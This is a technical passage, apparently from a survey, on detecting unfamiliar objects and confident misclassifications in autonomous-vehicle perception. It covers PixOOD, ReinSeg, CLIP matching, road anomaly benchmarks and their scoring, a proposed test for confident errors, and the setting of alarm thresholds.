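A bigger problem for detecting confident misclassifications is that the check measured distances between vectors of the network's 19 softmax outputs, not its inner features. If the network labels a moose "person" with near-certainty, its outputs are almost the same as for a real person, so the distance to the nearest stored example is small. The experiment therefore supports using distance to catch ordinary errors on known classes, but provides little evidence about whether it works for objects such as a moose.

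### PixOOD: many representatives per class

PixOOD, by Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, uses inner features from a separate network. DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into 1,024 numbers. Its weights stay fixed. PixOOD then works in three steps:

1. A small classifier gives the patch a raw score for each known class.
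2. The software finds the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 representatives per class.
3. It combines the score and the distance, $v$, into a likelihood ratio

$$r(v) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{known})}{p(v \mid \text{unknown})}$$

The density in the numerator is fitted to normal training patches. The one in the denominator is a very broad distribution that stands in for everything else, so PixOOD still relies on a vague guess about unusual objects. The software converts the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means only 5% of normal training patches look at least as unusual.

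The representatives are needed because a patch of a car may show a wheel or a windscreen, and the average of the two resembles neither. Vojíř and colleagues measured the effect on road pixels, averaged over three datasets:

| What the check uses | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's softmax confidence only | 73.9% | 6.9% |
| Distance to the nearest representative only | 81.1% | 5.7% |
| Both, with one average per class | 88.1% | 3.5% |
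| Both, with up to 200 representatives per class | 94.1% | 1.8% |
| Both, with up to 1,000 representatives per class | 94.8% | 1.6% |

PixOOD performed well on unfamiliar roads. A version trained on Cityscapes had an AP of 92.3% on road pixels in photographs from India, compared with 93.1% for a version trained on Indian roads. RbA, which flags regions that a segmentation network does not assign to any known class, had an AP of 76.1% when trained on Cityscapes and 95.8% when trained on Indian roads, even though it had also been trained with examples of unusual objects.

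PixOOD's results for whole images are weaker. The best version for whole images had an average AP of 76.8% on two datasets, while the version built for roads scored 25.8%. PixOOD also scores each patch by its appearance, so it can leave undetected holes in the middle of a large object and miss familiar parts in an impossible arrangement.

### ReinSeg: retrieval from the current scene

In *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), "retrieval" means taking information from the vehicle's eight current camera images, not from a library of known objects. The method adds these images to LIDO, an existing lidar check that compares the features of each point with averages for the known classes.

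The software divides the area around the vehicle into squares of 25 cm and makes a query vector for each square that contains lidar points. It also reduces the eight images to 896 vectors. Each query is compared with all 896, and softmax turns the similarities into weights $a_t$ for a weighted average of the image information $v_t$:

$$o = \sum_{t=1}^{896} a_t v_t$$

ReinSeg uses the result to adjust the features of the lidar points in that square, by at most 10% of each feature vector's length. It then rates each point using LIDO's frozen scoring method.

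On STU, a lidar benchmark of real roads with unexpected objects, the results were:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to the benchmark's normal scenes | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Adapted LIDO with extra trained layers but no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| ReinSeg without the 10% limit | 18.4% | 77.8% |

Most of the drop in false alarms came from adapting LIDO, before any images were used. Images raised AP, but they did not have to match the scene closely. When Zhang and colleagues supplied images from elsewhere on the same drive, AP fell by only 0.7 points. An FPR95 of 10.6% is still high, with about 10,500 normal points wrongly flagged per scan. ReinSeg took 46 ms per scan on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so speed is less of an obstacle.

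### Matching against text, and what pretraining has already seen

Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, had already proposed replacing features learned only from the known classes with features from a general pretrained network. With CLIP, which produces comparable vectors for images and text, a developer can also describe a known class in words instead of storing pictures of it.

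*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses CLIP to examine gaps in the area that a segmentation network has labelled as road. CLIP compares each gap with 19 descriptions, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP gives any description a probability above 0.8, the method treats the object as known.

The probability comes from softmax, so it depends only on how much better one description fits than the others. CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax. If an overturned trailer has a similarity of 0.25 to "traffic sign" and 0.20 to each of the other 18 descriptions, "traffic sign" gets a probability of 89% and the check accepts it. A developer could avoid this by setting a threshold on the similarity itself.

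To correct this, the method adds descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". If the trailer has a similarity of 0.27 to that description, the probability of "traffic sign" drops to 12%. On 100 photographs from Lost and Found, the extra descriptions raised AP from 67.4% to 75.0%. They changed the results by less than 0.3 points on the other datasets, so the benefit may depend on the kind of object.

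CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which almost certainly included moose. Moose can therefore be absent from the perception network's training data but present in the extractor's. An extractor that has learned to tell a moose from a person is more likely to place them far apart. "Unseen" can then mean absent from the pretraining images, which influence which differences the extractor can register, or absent from the stored driving examples, which determine which objects count as normal.

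Vojíř and colleagues avoid training on substitute anomalies because that would assume something about what anomalies look like. But DINOv2 may have learned from pictures of the same kinds of animals and objects that appear in the tests, and its training data could even include popular test photographs taken from the web. A good score on moose may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method detects objects that are also rare on the internet, such as the underside of a trailer at night.

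The pretraining data are therefore part of the evidence for the check. A developer should be able to identify the collection and extractor version it used, and to search the collection for the test objects and images. If nobody can search the collection, the developer can claim only that the test objects were new to the perception network, not that they were new to the check.

### When an unusual object lands on a known class

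All these distances depend on the extractor giving unusual objects unusual vectors. Training a discriminative network doesn't ensure this, because it rewards only differences that separate the known classes. If the network discards other differences, an unusual object can get the same vector as a known one, which is called feature collapse.

In the earlier example, the feature $x_1$ is enough to separate the stored signs, at 3 and 5, from the trucks, at 1 and 2. If the network drops $x_2$, it still classifies every stored example correctly, but the trailer is now at 4, the average of the signs. Its distance to the nearest sign is 1, the same as for the ordinary sign at 6. No choice of $k$, threshold or distance formula can distinguish two objects whose vectors are the same.

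The collapse is usually partial, and its extent depends on how the network was trained. Sun and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 network with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With this training, the nearest-neighbour check accepted 11% of unfamiliar images, down from 29%.

The type of network makes an even larger difference. Galesso and colleagues took features from four segmentation networks and searched for the nearest stored features. On the 60 web photographs of unusual road objects from 2019, AP was 28% with features from ResNet, an older convolutional network, and 79% with features from a vision transformer. A check that shares its features with the perception network can therefore work well, but not with every network.

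A network can get better at recognising known classes while getting worse at detecting unusual objects. Galesso and colleagues observed that detection of unusual objects tended to peak before training was complete and then decline. When Zhang and colleagues allowed LIDO to change along with the rest of ReinSeg, the IoU on known classes rose from 53% to 79%, but FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 51.8%. Collapse may explain this, or the scoring method may no longer have suited the altered features. AP rose to 40.0%, so detection worsened for the unusual points that were hardest to detect.

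Detection can also improve along with the network's accuracy. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, studied OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class based on distances to the class averages. Varying the training images raised one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 91% and OpenMax's AUROC from 81% to 85%. Developers therefore have to test the check again whenever they retrain the perception network.

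A separate extractor avoids some of these problems, at a cost:

| | Features from the perception network | Features from a separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing while driving | The search | A second network and the search |
| After retraining the perception network | Rebuild the store and reset the threshold | Keep the store |
| If the perception network gives a moose the vector of a person | The check receives the same vector | The check may still tell them apart |
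| Data to document | The driving data | The driving data and the pretraining data |

Benchmark scores do not show which approach is better. On the 60 web photographs, PixOOD had an AP of 84%, compared with 80% for the small transformer that Galesso and colleagues used, with network scores added. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's test of unusual objects, a version of the Galesso method scored 89% and PixOOD scored 86%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing features, because the networks also differ in size and training.

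The stronger argument for a separate feature extractor is that the check is supposed to catch the perception network's mistakes, and if the two share features, both can make the same mistake. Separate networks may still confuse the same objects, especially if they were trained on similar images, so how often they fail together has to be measured.

### Storage, search time and rare examples

Storing every vector soon becomes impractical. PixOOD's training set has about 2,500 images with roughly 8,200 patches each. At 1,024 numbers per patch and four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 84 GB. Keeping only 1,000 representative vectors for each of the 19 classes reduces this to 78 MB. Choosing the representatives took 17 hours on an A100 graphics card, but a developer only has to do it once per training set.

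The search still has to compare about 8,200 patches with 19,000 representatives, which is 156 million distances per frame. A check on a box detector needs far fewer because there is only one vector per object. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can find neighbours among billions of stored images in milliseconds. It may overlook the closest match, but this can only make it overestimate the distance. If the developer set the threshold with an exact search, the error is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss. A threshold set with the approximate search will be looser and can let more unusual objects through.

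The extractor also takes time. The full PixOOD needs 4.7 seconds for an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels, or 1.2 seconds at a coarser resolution. The trailer specification allows 2.0 seconds for everything before braking. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) cut the processing time to 13 ms on an embedded computer by using a smaller network and smaller images, but AP fell below 1% when they scored whole frames at full size.

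The best $k$ depends on the store. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. Galesso and colleagues used $k = 3$. A single mislabelled example can make an unusual object look normal if $k = 1$. A larger $k$ reduces that risk, but a valid kind of vehicle that appears only ten times in the store will always look unusual at $k = 50$, because most of its 50 nearest neighbours are other kinds of object.

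Rare but valid objects are a problem for every version. PixOOD flagged a convertible with a see-through roof, and mountains, which were absent from its training cities. Vojíř and colleagues explain that training on some cars does not make it accept every possible car. The way it chooses representatives may add to the problem, because each one is meant to cover a similar share of the training data, so rare appearances get fewer representatives than common ones.

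A developer can add rare examples to a nearest-neighbour store without retraining any network. But each addition makes the check accept whatever lies near the new example. After adding a lorry with an unusual pale load, for instance, the developer should test whether the check still rejects the overturned trailer.

### Inspecting the match

If the developer keeps the picture behind each stored vector, an assessor can see which example made the check accept a label. Suppose the check accepts "pedestrian" for a moose. If the closest match is a moose that someone labelled as a person, the fault is in the data, and deleting the example may fix it. If the match is an ordinary pedestrian who looks nothing like a moose, feature collapse is a more likely cause, and the developer may need a different extractor. If the check raises a false alarm on a normal van and its matches include no similar van,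 the store probably lacks examples of that type.

Not every version of this comparison can show a known example that resembles the object. A class average does not correspond to any picture, and neither do PixOOD's representatives, which are learned points in feature space. The developer could show the training patch closest to a representative, but a patch is only 14 × 14 pixels and may contain just a piece of a wheel. ReinSeg can show which parts of the current images received the most weight, but not a similar known example.

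A sensible-looking match can also mislead, because the picture shows which example was closest but not which of the 1,024 numbers made it close. For example, a pale trailer may match a pale van because of the sky behind both. An assessor can test for this by changing the background and checking whether the nearest example changes.

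## Testing the checks on road scenes

Researchers test a check on road scenes by running it on images in which people have marked the unusual objects pixel by pixel. The result depends heavily on the objects, on which pixels are scored and on whether the check was trained on unusual objects.

### The datasets

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, filmed pallets, balls and other obstacles on German streets in 112 short sequences. In every tenth frame, they outlined the obstacles precisely and the road coarsely. They left everything else unlabelled, so only about 15% of each image counts towards the score. They list 37 types of obstacle, while *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists 42 and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* groups those in the test images into nine. *Lost and Found* also treats children and bicycles as unusual, although both appear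 in Cityscapes, the dataset on which most of the tested networks train.

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) removed the sequences with children and bicycles and labelled the background, so that false alarms on buildings count too. They also pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes scenes. A check can score well on these images by detecting the pasting itself, and the real photographs help to expose this.

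RoadAnomaly consists of 60 photographs that Lis and colleagues collected from the web. Di Biase and colleagues considered this too few for their main experiments. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* cleaned and extended the collection, then added a second test with obstacles on the road. The test labels are secret, so researchers have to submit their predictions to a server.

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 lidar sequences with unusual objects for *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. For 68 of these, they placed the objects on quiet roads themselves.

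| Dataset | Test images | Unusual objects | What counts | AP of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 (1,068 in the original paper) | Real, staged: cargo, toys and other small items | Road and obstacles, 15% of pixels | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275, plus 100 for validation | The same, without children and bicycles | Obstacles and known classes, about 81% | 0.3% |
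| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000, plus 30 for validation | Pasted: 12 classes, such as cow and sofa | All except unclear regions | 2.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Real, from the web: animals, rocks, debris | Whole image | 10% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 | Real, from the web: 26 types | 96% of pixels | 14% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 | Real, staged: 31 types | Road and obstacles, 39% | 0.3% |
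| STU | 8,022 scans in 51 sequences | Real, mostly staged: chairs, buckets and others | Lidar points within 50 m | Below 0.1% |

STU's evaluation stops at 50 m, and most of its objects are less than a metre high. A developer testing against the trailer specification would therefore need separate recordings of large obstacles at 112 to 180 m.

### How to read a score

The last column varies so much because the AP of a random guess equals the share of unusual pixels. An AP of 50% is about 3.5 times the random level on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies and more than 150 times that level on its obstacles.

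Pixel scores also give more weight to large, nearby objects. Suppose a test contains one object of 10,000 pixels and ten distant ones of 50 pixels each. A check that finds only the large one catches 95% of the unusual pixels but misses ten of the 11 objects.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore also counts whole regions. It joins neighbouring flagged pixels and divides the area they share with an obstacle by the area that either covers, leaving out pixels that correctly cover another obstacle. If an obstacle counts as found when this overlap exceeds 25%, the results for the 388 obstacles are:

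| Method | AP | Obstacles missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road erased and filled in | 52.6% | 79 | 580 |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 133 | 352 |
| Maximized entropy, which trains the network to be unsure about outliers | 85.1% | 136 | 151 |

The method with the lowest AP missed the fewest obstacles but produced almost four times as many false regions as the method with the highest AP. Even 151 false regions is nearly one for every two photographs.

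These counts are optimistic in one respect, because the benchmark uses the test labels to choose the threshold that best balances precision and recall for each method. A vehicle needs a threshold set beforehand, so a developer should choose it on separate data and keep it fixed during the test.

### Results under the same rules

The table compares methods on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan test images. The figures for the last four methods come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), and the others come from the benchmark's 2021 paper. "Outliers" means the method was trained with examples of unusual objects or regions, a practice called outlier exposure.

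| Method | Type | Outliers | Anomalies: AP | Anomalies: FPR95 | Obstacles: AP | Obstacles: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Other | No | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Scene redrawn from labels (2019) | Generative | No | 52.3% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% |
| SynBoost | Generative | Yes | 56.4% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 3.1% |
| Road erased and filled in | Generative | No | – | – | 52.6% | 47.1% |
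| Mahalanobis distance | Closest-match | No | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| PixOOD | Closest-match | No | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| Maskomaly | Other | No | 93.4% | 6.9% | – | – |
| UEM | Other | Yes | 95.6% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% |
| LARAD | Other | Yes | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

Maskomaly looks for regions that a segmentation network does not confidently assign to a known class, and UEM compares how likely a pixel is to be known or unknown. The newer methods score far higher than the generative ones, but they also use newer segmentation networks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of generating images. Outlier exposure isn't essential, since Maskomaly's AP on anomalies is only about three points lower than LARAD's. The PixOOD row probably refers to an earlier or different version, because its developers report an AP of 86% on the same anomaly test.

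Published tables often mix evaluation rules without warning. Mu and colleagues give PixOOD an AP of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly, whereas PixOOD's developers report 84% for whole images, so the higher figure probably covers only the road. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Mu and colleagues give another method, Mask2Anomaly, 46.0%, while *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* gives it 69.4% on the validation images. This 23-point difference probably comes from the choice of images.

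On STU, the best baseline that Nekrasov and colleagues tested averaged three networks and had an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58.1%. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AP of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on the same test set, for a detector trained with artificial outliers made by raising patches of road into bumps.

The new method did less well when scored on whole objects. It matched only 26% of them with an overlap above 50%, no more than a simple baseline that uses the largest raw class score. It did raise fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects it flagged were real, compared with 1% for the baseline. The method had matched 51% of objects on the validation set, so validation results can be a poor guide to performance on new scenes.

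### PixOOD in real time, on and off the road

In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues published a version of PixOOD fast enough for a vehicle. Their target was 25 images per second. They used a small feature extractor and moved the final scoring step from the main processor to the graphics processor, where precomputed tables replace most of the calculation. They then compiled the whole pipeline for the hardware and ran it with 16-bit numbers.

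| Computer | Longest image side | Original scoring | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, for vehicles and robots | 640 pixels | 240 ms | 13 ms (75 images per second) |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 896 pixels | 448 ms | 28 ms (36 per second) |
| Desktop with an RTX 4060 | 640 pixels | 109 ms | 5.5 ms (182 per second) |
| Desktop with an RTX 4060 | 896 pixels | 206 ms | 12 ms (80 per second) |

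The times leave out loading and normalising the image. On the Orin, the graphics processor used 0.44 joules per image at the smaller size, down from at least 1.8.

They measured accuracy on Lost and Found at full size, first on the road region and then on the whole frame:

| Feature extractor | Road region: AP | Road region: FPR95 | Whole frame: AP | Whole frame: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 70.5% |
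| DINOv3, a newer model | 78.9% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 62.1% |

To catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the DINOv2 version wrongly flags about 5,800 pixels per frame when the evaluation covers only the road, and about 1.5 million of the frame's 2.1 million pixels when it covers the whole frame. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.1% on whole frames, so 0.2% is close to useless.

The whole-frame result may overstate the false alarms. De Martino and colleagues treat Lost and Found as fully labelled, but Blum and colleagues and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* both say that only the obstacles and the road are labelled. If everything else counts as normal, flagging an unusual object beside the road counts as a false alarm. Most of the alarms are probably still real errors, because such objects could hardly fill 70% of the frame. PixOOD need not make so many errors, since another version did far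 better on whole images from two other datasets, though the unusual objects there may have been much larger.

A planner could ignore alarms away from the road, but it would have to find the road itself. The benchmark uses an outline drawn by people. Which area is scored can make a very large difference, as it did for the road-erasing method of Lis and colleagues. A realistic test should score the area that the vehicle's own software considers drivable.

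The study also doesn't report speed and road accuracy for the same image size. It gives speeds only for images of 640 and 896 pixels, and road accuracy only for 2,048. At 112 m, the overturned trailer is about 49 pixels high in a full-size frame but only 15 in a 640-pixel one, roughly the height of a single DINOv2 patch.

Results from railways suggest how much image size could matter. On 1,800 real railway images with artificial obstacles added, the DINOv2 version's average precision fell from 46.8% at 896 pixels to 39.5% at 640. The DINOv3 version, which uses larger patches, fell from 56.8% at 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy at the image size the vehicle will use.

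### Weather and synthetic scenes

Most of these photographs show clear weather. Liu and colleagues built ClimaOoD to cover other conditions. Its 1,200 synthetic test images contain 93 types of unusual object and combine six kinds of scene with clear weather, rain, fog, snow, cloud and night.

Weather made little difference to the four methods that Liu and colleagues tested. In their table, bad conditions lower AP by at most two points in any kind of scene. Their text describes losses of three to five points in tunnels and at night, but the table does not support those figures.

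The kind of scene mattered more than the weather. In clear conditions, the method with the highest average AP scored 88.0% in car parks, 83.5% on highways (the setting of the trailer specification) and 70.5% in tunnels. All of these images are synthetic, and an image generator may not reproduce drops on a lens or headlights reflected from a wet road, so the small effect of weather here is weak evidence about the effect of real rain.

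The evidence for the larger ClimaOoD training set is better because it comes from tests on real photographs. Liu and colleagues trained the four methods with and without ClimaOoD, then compared them on four existing datasets. AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and FPR95 fell in 14. The individual AP gains average 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3.25 the paper states.

The ClimaOoD paper also compares training sets of equal size to find the source of the gains. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, replacing the original synthetic images with ClimaOoD's clear city streets raised one method's AP from 88.5% to 89.8%. Using all of ClimaOoD's scenes and weather raised it to 91.1%. Variety helped, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of weather from the effect of more kinds of scene.

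### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A traffic cone is normal beside the road but a hazard in the middle of a lane. A check based only on unfamiliar appearance may accept the cone in both places. Mu and colleagues designed LARAD to use the layout of the scene as well as appearance.

The training images were made by cutting ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes pictures and pasting them onto the road. People then removed implausible results, such as floating objects, which left more than 6,000 images. LARAD adds a small branch to an existing segmentation network and trains only that branch, so the network's normal labels stay the same. The branch relates each image patch to its neighbours before it marks unusual regions.

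On RoadAnomaly, adding the misplaced objects to two other sets of synthetic outliers raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1%. Leaving out the step that relates neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3%. Using layout therefore seems to help. However, RoadAnomaly mainly contains unfamiliar objects, so these figures do not directly measure how well LARAD detects a familiar object in the wrong place.

LARAD performed worse on the small obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost & Found (77.8% AP, 11.6% FPR95) than on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static (98.0% AP). It also wrongly flagged a carriage and distant mountains, which had not appeared in its training scenes. It took 73 ms per image on an RTX 4090.

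LARAD could miss some confident misclassifications because its extra branch searches for unusual objects only in patches where the segmentation network's confidence is below about 90%. If the network labels a sofa "road" with 99% confidence, the branch skips it, although later steps may still mark some of its pixels. Letting the branch search everywhere lowered AP on RoadAnomaly by only 0.8 points and raised FPR95 from 4.0% to 5.6%. This trade-off may be worthwhile, but we can't tell from these scores because they do not separate confident errors from low-confidence ones.

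### A test for confident errors

AP and FPR95 treat all unusual pixels alike, whatever label the perception network gave them. Yet networks make confident errors on these benchmarks. Blum and colleagues show a tiger that a network confidently labelled "person". Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road labelled "other vehicle" with high certainty, and report that networks often label large unusual objects as pedestrians or vehicles.

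Suppose a network gives a wrong, dangerous label to 150 unusual objects, and two checks have the same false-alarm rate:

| Network's confidence in the wrong label | Objects | Rejected by check A | Rejected by check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| 0.9 or higher | 50 | 22 | 42 |
| All | 150 | 120 | 120 |

Both checks catch 80% of the objects, but check A mostly catches those the network already labels with low confidence. If the planner acts only on labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, check A misses 56% of the errors it would act on, and check B misses 16%.

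A test that measures this difference could run as follows:

1. Collect scenes with unusual objects that nobody used to build or tune the network or the check, along with recordings of ordinary driving.
2. Run the perception network alone. For each unusual object, record the label, the confidence, the distance and whether the network detected it at all. For a segmentation network, use the label that covers most of the object and the average confidence there.
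3. Set aside objects that the network overlooked, labelled harmlessly or labelled with too little confidence for the planner to act. Report the size of each group.
4. Run the check on the remaining objects, which are the confident misclassifications, with a threshold fixed in advance. Count how many it rejects before the braking deadline.
5. Run the check on the ordinary driving with the same threshold. Count the correct outputs it rejects, and add any confident errors on known classes to the results as a separate group.

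The confidence limit in step 3 has to come from the planner. If the planner acts on every box above 0.40, a limit of 0.9 would leave many dangerous errors uncounted. If the planner has no single limit, the developer can report the results for several.

For a segmentation network, the developer must also decide how much of an object the check must flag. Half of the wrongly labelled pixels is a reasonable starting point, but for a trailer across the lane, the part in the car's path matters most. The developer should make this decision before looking at the results.

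STU and Lost and Found suit this test best because their labels track individual objects through a sequence. Testers can therefore count misses per approach, as the trailer specification requires. RoadAnomaly contains only single photographs, and outsiders cannot sort the objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan test images because the labels are secret.

Retraining the network can change which objects it confidently mislabels, so the developer then has to repeat the test from step 2.

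## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

An engineer has to choose the suspicion score at which a check raises an alarm and how the car responds. These choices depend on each other, because more false alarms are acceptable if the car slows slightly for each one than if it brakes hard.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

Suppose a car checks 20 objects ten times a second, or 720,000 checks an hour. Researchers often set the threshold to accept 95% of known objects, which would cause ten false alarms a second in this car. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 1.4 in a billion per check, if the checks were independent.

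A threshold that allows fewer false alarms also catches fewer anomalies. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a monitor for vehicle fleets that caught 52.9% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 23.4% at 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce two false alarms a second in the example.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

One remedy is to act only after $k$ consecutive alarms on the same object. If each frame has an independent false-alarm probability $p$, the car reacts falsely about $720{,}000\,(1-p)\,p^k$ times an hour, counting each unbroken run once. But consecutive frames show the same object in almost the same light and position. If a false alarm has a probability $r$ of recurring in the next frame, the figure becomes $720{,}000\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{k-1}$. The table uses $p = 5\%$ and $r = 90\%$:

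| Alarms required in a row | Delay after the first alarm | False reactions if frames are independent | False reactions if 90% of false alarms recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 34,200 an hour | 3,600 an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 86 an hour | 2,900 an hour |
| 7 | 0.6 s | One in 1,900 hours | 1,900 an hour |
| 145 | 14.4 s | Practically none | One in 1,100 hours |

With correlated frames, meeting the target of one false reaction per 1,000 hours requires 145 alarms in a row, which take far longer than the 2.0 seconds available in the overturned-trailer specification. Some false alarms also persist whatever the value of $k$, for example when a convertible with a see-through roof looks unusual in every frame.

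Requiring an alarm to persist also causes misses. If a check has an independent 80% chance of flagging the trailer in each frame, the chance of seven alarms in a row within two seconds is only 68%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor that flags contradictions between a driving model's stated reasoning and its planned path. In a test with only 25 real contradictions, requiring two consecutive flags raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Requiring three cut recall to 0.44 without improving precision further.

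A monitor can also learn from several frames instead of counting alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one to recognise when a lidar detector has missed an object. At a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with missed objects, using several frames lowered the false-alarm rate from 82% to 76%, compared with 87% for a nearest-neighbour check. The small gain suggests that extra frames cannot make up for a weak signal, although missed objects are a different problem from wrong labels.

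Two thresholds can stop an alarm from flickering. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, use a safety score $g_t$, where higher is safer, and set the alarm $y_t$ by

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g_t \ge \theta_{\text{high}} \\ 1 & \text{if } g_t \le \theta_{\text{low}} \\ y_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once on, the alarm stays on until the score is clearly safe again.

### Choosing the threshold from held-out data

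To set the threshold, an engineer runs the check on correctly labelled objects that played no part in building it, then sorts their $N$ scores. Conformal prediction turns this procedure into a guarantee. As *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains, the threshold $C$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest score, and a new score $P$ then satisfies

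$$\mathbb{P}(P \le C) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 1,000 scores and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5%, $C$ is the 951st smallest score, which is the 50th highest.

This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out objects, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the threshold in the example moves from the 50th highest score to about the 41st.

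The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ scores. For a rate $\alpha$ of 1.4 in a billion, that is about 720 million scores, or every check from 1,000 hours of driving.

Both guarantees assume that the held-out and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the data are reordered (*WATCH*, 2025). Frames from one drive violate this assumption because neighbouring frames resemble each other. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore adapts the method to give a guarantee for a whole trajectory. An engineer could similarly record only the highest score from each one-hour drive. Limiting false alarms to one drive in 1,000 would then take at least 999 recorded drives, and the limit would hold only for drives similar to those recorded.

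The threshold limits how often the check rejects normal objects. This guarantee assumes that new objects come from the same distribution as the normal ones, which is not true of a new kind of object, such as a moose. The moose's score may be extreme enough to trigger the alarm, or it may be the same as a pedestrian's. The guarantee doesn't cover either case, and more driving cannot fix this.

Guaranteeing a miss rate requires examples of what the check must catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a fire alarm, and engineers can collect pictures of fires. Sinha and colleagues also need examples of the failure, such as an aircraft's vision system failing in rain after training in clear weather. If an engineer derives a bound on the miss rate from recordings of moose, it applies to similar moose but not to overturned trailers.

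### Separate thresholds by class and distance

With a single threshold, the overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of objects. If 90% of the held-out objects are nearby cars with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% are distant pedestrians with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is 5%. Separate thresholds could bring both groups to 5%, but each group then needs its own data. Ten classes in four distance bands make 40 groups, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 scores in each group. That many scores may be hard to collect for distant trains.

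The check also has to use the threshold for the label the network gave, which may be wrong. For example, it tests a moose labelled "pedestrian" against the pedestrian threshold, which will be loose if pedestrians vary widely in appearance.

Engineers cannot simply copy thresholds from one detector to another. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) looked for the confidence below which a detector should discard its bounding boxes. The best value was around 0.30 for one detector and 0.70 for another. They then set a separate value for each class.

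### Rejecting the whole image

Oksuz and colleagues also built detectors that can reject an entire image. They argue it is unclear what counts as an unfamiliar object, because training images contain many unlabelled objects that the detector learns to treat as background. An unfamiliar image is easier to define, as one that contains none of the known classes.

Their method takes the three most confident detections in an image and averages $1-p$, where $p$ is a detection's confidence. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. To set the threshold without using unfamiliar images, they blacked out the known objects in ordinary ones. For a Faster R-CNN detector trained on driving images, the average separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 97.3%.

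Whole-image rejection works poorly for a single unusual object in normal traffic. If an image shows a moose and three cars that the detector labels with 99% confidence, the average uncertainty is at most 0.01 and the detector accepts the image. A confident label for the moose can only lower the average. Whole-image rejection is better suited to a blocked camera or a scene outside the operational design domain, where the car should stop relying on any of the camera's detections.

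### Whether the unfamiliar object matters

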